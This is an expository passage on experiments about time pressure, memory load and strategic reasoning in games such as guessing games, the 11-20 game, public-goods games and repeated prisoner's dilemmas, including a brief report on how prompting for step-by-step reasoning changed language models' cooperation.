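Experimenters can make thinking harder without changing the payoffs, for instance by setting a deadline or giving players something else to remember. Because the payoffs stay the same, any change in behaviour can't be due to a larger bonus making a sure amount look small. Players under such pressure often switch to simpler rules, but they do not reliably play safe or cooperate more.

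### Remembering letters while guessing

At the University of California, San Diego, 111 people played two-person guessing games while holding a string of random letters in memory. In a game of this kind, Ann might name a number from 100 to 500, and Bob one from 300 to 900. Ann earns more the closer she comes to 0.7 times Bob's number, and Bob earns more the closer he comes to 1.3 times hers. If Ann thinks Bob chooses at random, she expects 600 on average and names 420, which takes one step of reasoning. If she thinks Bob expects her to choose at random, she expects him to name 390, so she names 273.

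Players had 15 seconds to memorise either three or seven letters. They then had 90 seconds for the game and could not submit a number early. If they recalled the letters wrongly, they risked losing their payment. Each pair stayed together for 16 games and saw no results between games.

The researcher varied the length of both players' strings. In some games the partner knew how long the player's string was, and in others the partner knew only that it was equally likely to have three or seven letters. In the cost-benefit model, people stop reasoning when the effort of another step outweighs its benefit, and they go no further than they need to against the opponent they expect. Lengthening either player's string, or telling the partner that the player's string is long, should therefore never make anyone reason further. The table shows how often a player's estimated level fell or rose between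 two games. In the remaining cases it stayed the same.

| Change | Circumstances | Level fell | Level rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player's string grows from 3 to 7 letters** | Partner has 7 | 40% | 11% |
| | Partner has 3 | 21% | 36% |
| **Partner's string grows from 3 to 7 letters** | Player has 3 | 24% | 20% |
| | Player has 7 | 16% | 43% |
| **Partner learns that the player has 7** | Partner has 3 | 35% | 12% |

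The first and last rows fit the model well, though the effect in the last row reversed when the partner had seven letters. In the first row, the longer string lowered the average level by about 0.77 steps. The second and fourth rows contradict the model.

The fourth result may be partly due to guesses having little room to fall to a lower level, since between 70% and 84% were already at level 1 when the player had seven letters and the partner three. To explain the second row, the researcher suggests that players tried harder when they saw that their partner had an easier task. The two games compared in that row also had different limits, so the difference between them can't be attributed to the letters alone.

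Some of the changes are probably classification errors, because only 42% of guesses matched a level exactly and the researcher assigned the others to the most likely level. People who scored well on a short reasoning test followed the model's predictions more consistently. Among people who scored lower, giving the partner a longer string raised the player's level in 51% of comparisons when the player's own string had seven letters.

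Each player also faced a computer that they knew would play an equilibrium strategy. When players had to remember three letters, they reasoned less far against their partner than against the computer in 48% of comparisons, and further in fewer than 20%. They could apparently have taken more steps against a person but did not expect to gain from it. However, the instructions for the computer games explained what an equilibrium is, which may have helped players reason further in those games.

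### Fifteen seconds to choose

In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter (2013) gave one group of students in Innsbruck three minutes to decide and another group 15 seconds. Both groups played the original 11–20 game, with a bonus of 20 tokens for naming one less than the opponent and none for a tie. To keep the hurried students from working out a choice in advance, the instructions left out the range of numbers and the bonus rule, which appeared on the screen only when the clock started. Of 80 hurried students, 15 missed the deadline and earned nothing.

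| Number named | Equilibrium | Three minutes | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| **18 or 19** | 25% | 53% | 28% |
| **15 to 17** | 70% | 26% | 43% |
| **11 to 14** | 0% | 14% | 22% |

The hurried students' choices did not differ significantly from equilibrium, while the other group's did. Lindner and Sutter call the match "perhaps coincidental". They can rule out that all the hurried students picked at random, but not that half did while the other half played the equilibrium. The details also fit equilibrium poorly. More than a fifth of the hurried students named numbers that the equilibrium never uses. Another fifth named 15, in the middle of the range, while only 5% named 16, though the two would be equally common in equilibrium.

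The students were harder to exploit when they were hurried. The best reply to the unhurried group was 17, which would have earned 23.8 tokens on average, or 3.8 more than the safe option of naming 20. The hurried group chose more erratically, so the best reply to them, 19, would have earned only 20.6 tokens on average, or 0.6 more than the safe option.

But the hurried students did not take the safe option more often. If paired at random with one another, those who met the deadline would average about 18.2 tokens, less than the 20 that the safe option guaranteed. The unhurried students would average about 20.1. The deadline therefore lowered joint earnings even without counting the students who missed it.

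### Playing safe or ignoring the opponent

A player in a hurry can simplify a game in several ways. Suppose one action yields 9 or 1, depending on the opponent's move, and another always yields 4. A maximin player takes the sure 4. A level-1 player treats the opponent's moves as equally likely and takes the first action, which averages 5. Both save effort by ignoring the opponent's payoffs, but only the maximin player is being cautious.

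Spiliopoulos, Ortmann and Zhang (2018), in *Complexity, attention, and choice in games under time constraints*, studied which decision rules people use when time is limited. Subjects played 29 games under different time limits while software recorded which payoffs they looked at. The researchers ranked the rules by the number of elementary operations each requires, such as reading a payoff or adding two numbers, and estimated how often people used each one.

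With less time, more people used level-1 reasoning or aimed for the best joint outcome, and fewer played the Nash equilibrium. They were also more likely never to look at the opponent's payoffs. These shortcuts did not significantly reduce their earnings, so they seem to have been a sensible response to the deadline.

This evidence suggests that hurried players ignore the opponent's incentives rather than seek safety. The Innsbruck results also suggest that they don't seek safety, since the share naming 20 stayed at 8%. But level-1 reasoning can't explain those results. A player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to name any of the ten numbers should name 19, which earns 21 on average, yet the hurried students named 19 less often than the others (11% against 19%). Some of them may not have understood the game, since they had only 15 seconds to read an unfamiliar rule and act on it.

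Time pressure can also change people's attitudes toward risk. In choices between lotteries that offer only gains, most experiments find that hurried people take more risks, although some find no such change. *A Social Heuristics Hypothesis for the Stag Hunt* predicts a similar effect in a game where players choose between a safe action and one that pays more if both take it. People who are used to others taking the risky action in daily life should take it more often when they decide quickly. An experimenter who sees fewer safe choices under a deadline therefore can't assume that the deadline changed behavior by making reasoning harder.

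### Simple rules that people learn from experience

A rule that takes little effort can be worth keeping even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. In *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games*, Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder (2023) propose that people use the rules that give the highest payoffs, minus mental effort, across the games they usually play. People who mostly play games of conflict would then learn to look for high guaranteed payoffs, while those whose interests usually coincide with others' would learn to look for outcomes that are good for everyone.

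To test this, the researchers divided 600 people into groups of 30 and had each person play 50 games online, each time against a randomly chosen member of their group. For half the players, outcomes that were good for one side were usually good for the other. For the rest, they were usually bad for the other. Four games were the same for everyone and came late in the sequence, after the players had had time to form habits. One of the four had a safe option, the third action below:

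| Action | Other plays 1st | Other plays 2nd | Other plays 3rd | Chosen after common interests | Chosen after conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1st** | 8 | 2 | 0 | 64% | 25% |
| **2nd** | 6 | 6 | 2 | 18% | 27% |
| **3rd** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 18% | 48% |

Players used to conflict took the sure 5 more than twice as often as players used to common interests. As a group they still averaged less than 5, because many of those who passed it up took a risk that failed. In another of the four games, a prisoner's dilemma with an extra action that almost nobody chose, 53% of the players used to common interests cooperated, compared with 34% of those used to conflict. Players used to common interests earned more in all four games.

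The pattern resembles the simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues, in which players who were penalized for each separate rule adopted one general preference, which was altruistic or spiteful depending on the mix of games. In both cases, whether saving effort helps or harms the players as a group depends on what they are used to.

Callaway and colleagues also estimated the costs of thinking, assuming they were the same for both groups, and calculated which mixture of rules would do best in each group's games. In games not used to estimate the costs, these mixtures predicted the most common choice in 88% of cases, compared with 80% for a standard model in which people make errors and reason at most two steps. Choosing the rules to match each group's behaviour, instead of calculating which were best, hardly improved the predictions.

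Playing games with common interests might instead have made people care more about their opponents. A model that combined this concern with level-k reasoning predicted play in those games less well than the best models of learned rules did. The two kinds of model did about equally well in games of conflict.

This work estimates the costs of thinking from people's choices. The same estimates have to fit two groups and predict choices in new games, so they can't explain just any behaviour. But the researchers changed only which rules earned high payoffs, not how hard it was to think, so they did not test whether people would give up a familiar rule if a better one became easier to use.

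### Harder games

Even without a deadline, some games take more thought than others. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people in 2,416 different games for *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. Each game had two players with two actions each, and players saw no results between games.

A neural network trained to predict the players' choices served as the benchmark. On a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for the network's accuracy, Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model of people who reason one step, make errors and dislike risk scored 82%. Another model scored 96%. It assumes that everyone reasons two steps, but that the size of their own errors, and of the errors they expect from others, depends on the game. Letting the number of steps also vary between games added only one percentage point.

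In these games, difficulty seems to make people less accurate rather than make them stop reasoning earlier. This fits models in which precision takes effort, such as logit choice, better than models in which each step of reasoning takes effort. However, a choice between only two actions reveals little about how many steps a player has taken, so these games are not a strong test of whether depth of reasoning varies.

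Zhu and colleagues also built a complexity index from features of the payoffs, such as how unequal they are and how many rounds of reasoning lead to the equilibrium. In games that scored higher on the index, choices depended less on which action had the higher expected payoff. People also took longer to choose and, in a follow-up experiment, felt less sure of their answers. The index correlated only weakly with decision time and confidence (between 0.21 and 0.24), accounting for about 5% of the differences between games in either measure.

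### Does less thinking lead to more cooperation?

If people cooperate by habit and have to calculate to be selfish, they should cooperate more when they have less time to decide. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported this pattern in 2012 in a public-goods game. Four players each decide how much money to put into a shared pot, and the experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally. A player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so giving nothing earns each player the most, although all four earn more if everyone gives than if no one does.

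In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of these experiments, in which people had to decide how much to give either within ten seconds or after waiting at least ten. When the researchers counted everyone, the hurried group gave no more than the others, so the deadline itself seems to have had no effect. When they excluded people who broke their time limit, the hurried group gave about ten percentage points more. But this removed roughly two thirds of the hurried group, and those who remained may have been people who give readily anyway.

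Mistakes can also look like generosity. When the selfish choice is to give nothing, a confused player can only err by giving too much. In one experiment, errors were more common among faster decisions. In another, people who clearly understood the game became more selfish under time pressure.

Hurried people may also act selfishly because they don't check how their choice affects others. In one laboratory experiment, people could find out whether the option that was best for them would harm someone else. Under time pressure, more of them chose not to find out, and more took the self-serving option. When the experimenters displayed all the payoffs, time pressure had no direct effect on selfishness.

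The theory that predicting others takes effort gives little reason to expect time pressure to raise or lower cooperation in general. A player in a single prisoner's dilemma has no need to predict the other, so skipping the prediction saves no effort. The simple rules that hurried people use also lead to different choices. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who averages their own payoffs gets 2 for defecting and 1 for cooperating, so they defect. A player who looks for the highest joint payoff cooperates, because mutual cooperation has the highest total. Which rule comes to mind first may depend on experience. An analysis of several repeated-game experiments found that people were faster to cooperate than to defect in cooperative groups, and slower in uncooperative ones.

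Language models allow a more direct comparison because researchers can ask the same model to answer at once or to reason first. In 2025, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University tested models in a public-goods game in which each player either contributed 100 points or kept them. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, contributed 96% of the time. Prompting it to work through five or six steps first cut its cooperation by nearly half. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed 20% of the time, though the two models differ in more than reasoning.

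The models' points in this game did not depend on how long they reasoned, so the result shows how reasoning changed their choices but not whether they would have given up points to reason. For a player who cares only about its own points, reasoning that leads it to keep its 100 is worth 50 points. If the charge for reasoning were higher than that, the player would do better to answer at once.

### Showing players how many rounds remain

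Repeated games offer a sharper test because the theory identifies exactly which piece of thinking is supposed to take effort. Halpern and Pass argue that players can cooperate in a game with a known last round because keeping count of the rounds takes effort. They proposed, but did not run, an experiment in which players see a counter of the remaining rounds.

In their model, the counter would act as another input, like the opponent's previous move. A program could defect in the last round without using any memory, so tit for tat would no longer be a best response to itself. By backward induction, constant defection would then be the only equilibrium.

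The counter has to remove the entire cost of keeping count. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) points out that any positive cost of memory, however small, can sustain tit for tat if the game is long enough. In a long game, an aid that only makes counting easier should therefore not change how people play, while a round number that is always in view should end cooperation.

If people kept cooperating when they could see the counter, the effort of counting could not be what sustains their cooperation. A fall in cooperation would be harder to interpret, because a counter also draws attention to the end of the game. Experimenters could check for this by reminding a second group that the game will end, without saying when.

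Researchers can also measure the cost of memory separately. In one experiment, people followed rules that told them to keep choosing one letter until a certain signal appeared and then switch to another. They then stated how much they would pay to avoid following each rule again. Such rules are finite automata, so these amounts show the price people put on features such as an extra state. An experimenter who measured this price for each person before the repeated game could test whether the theory predicts who cooperates, without inferring the cost from the game itself.
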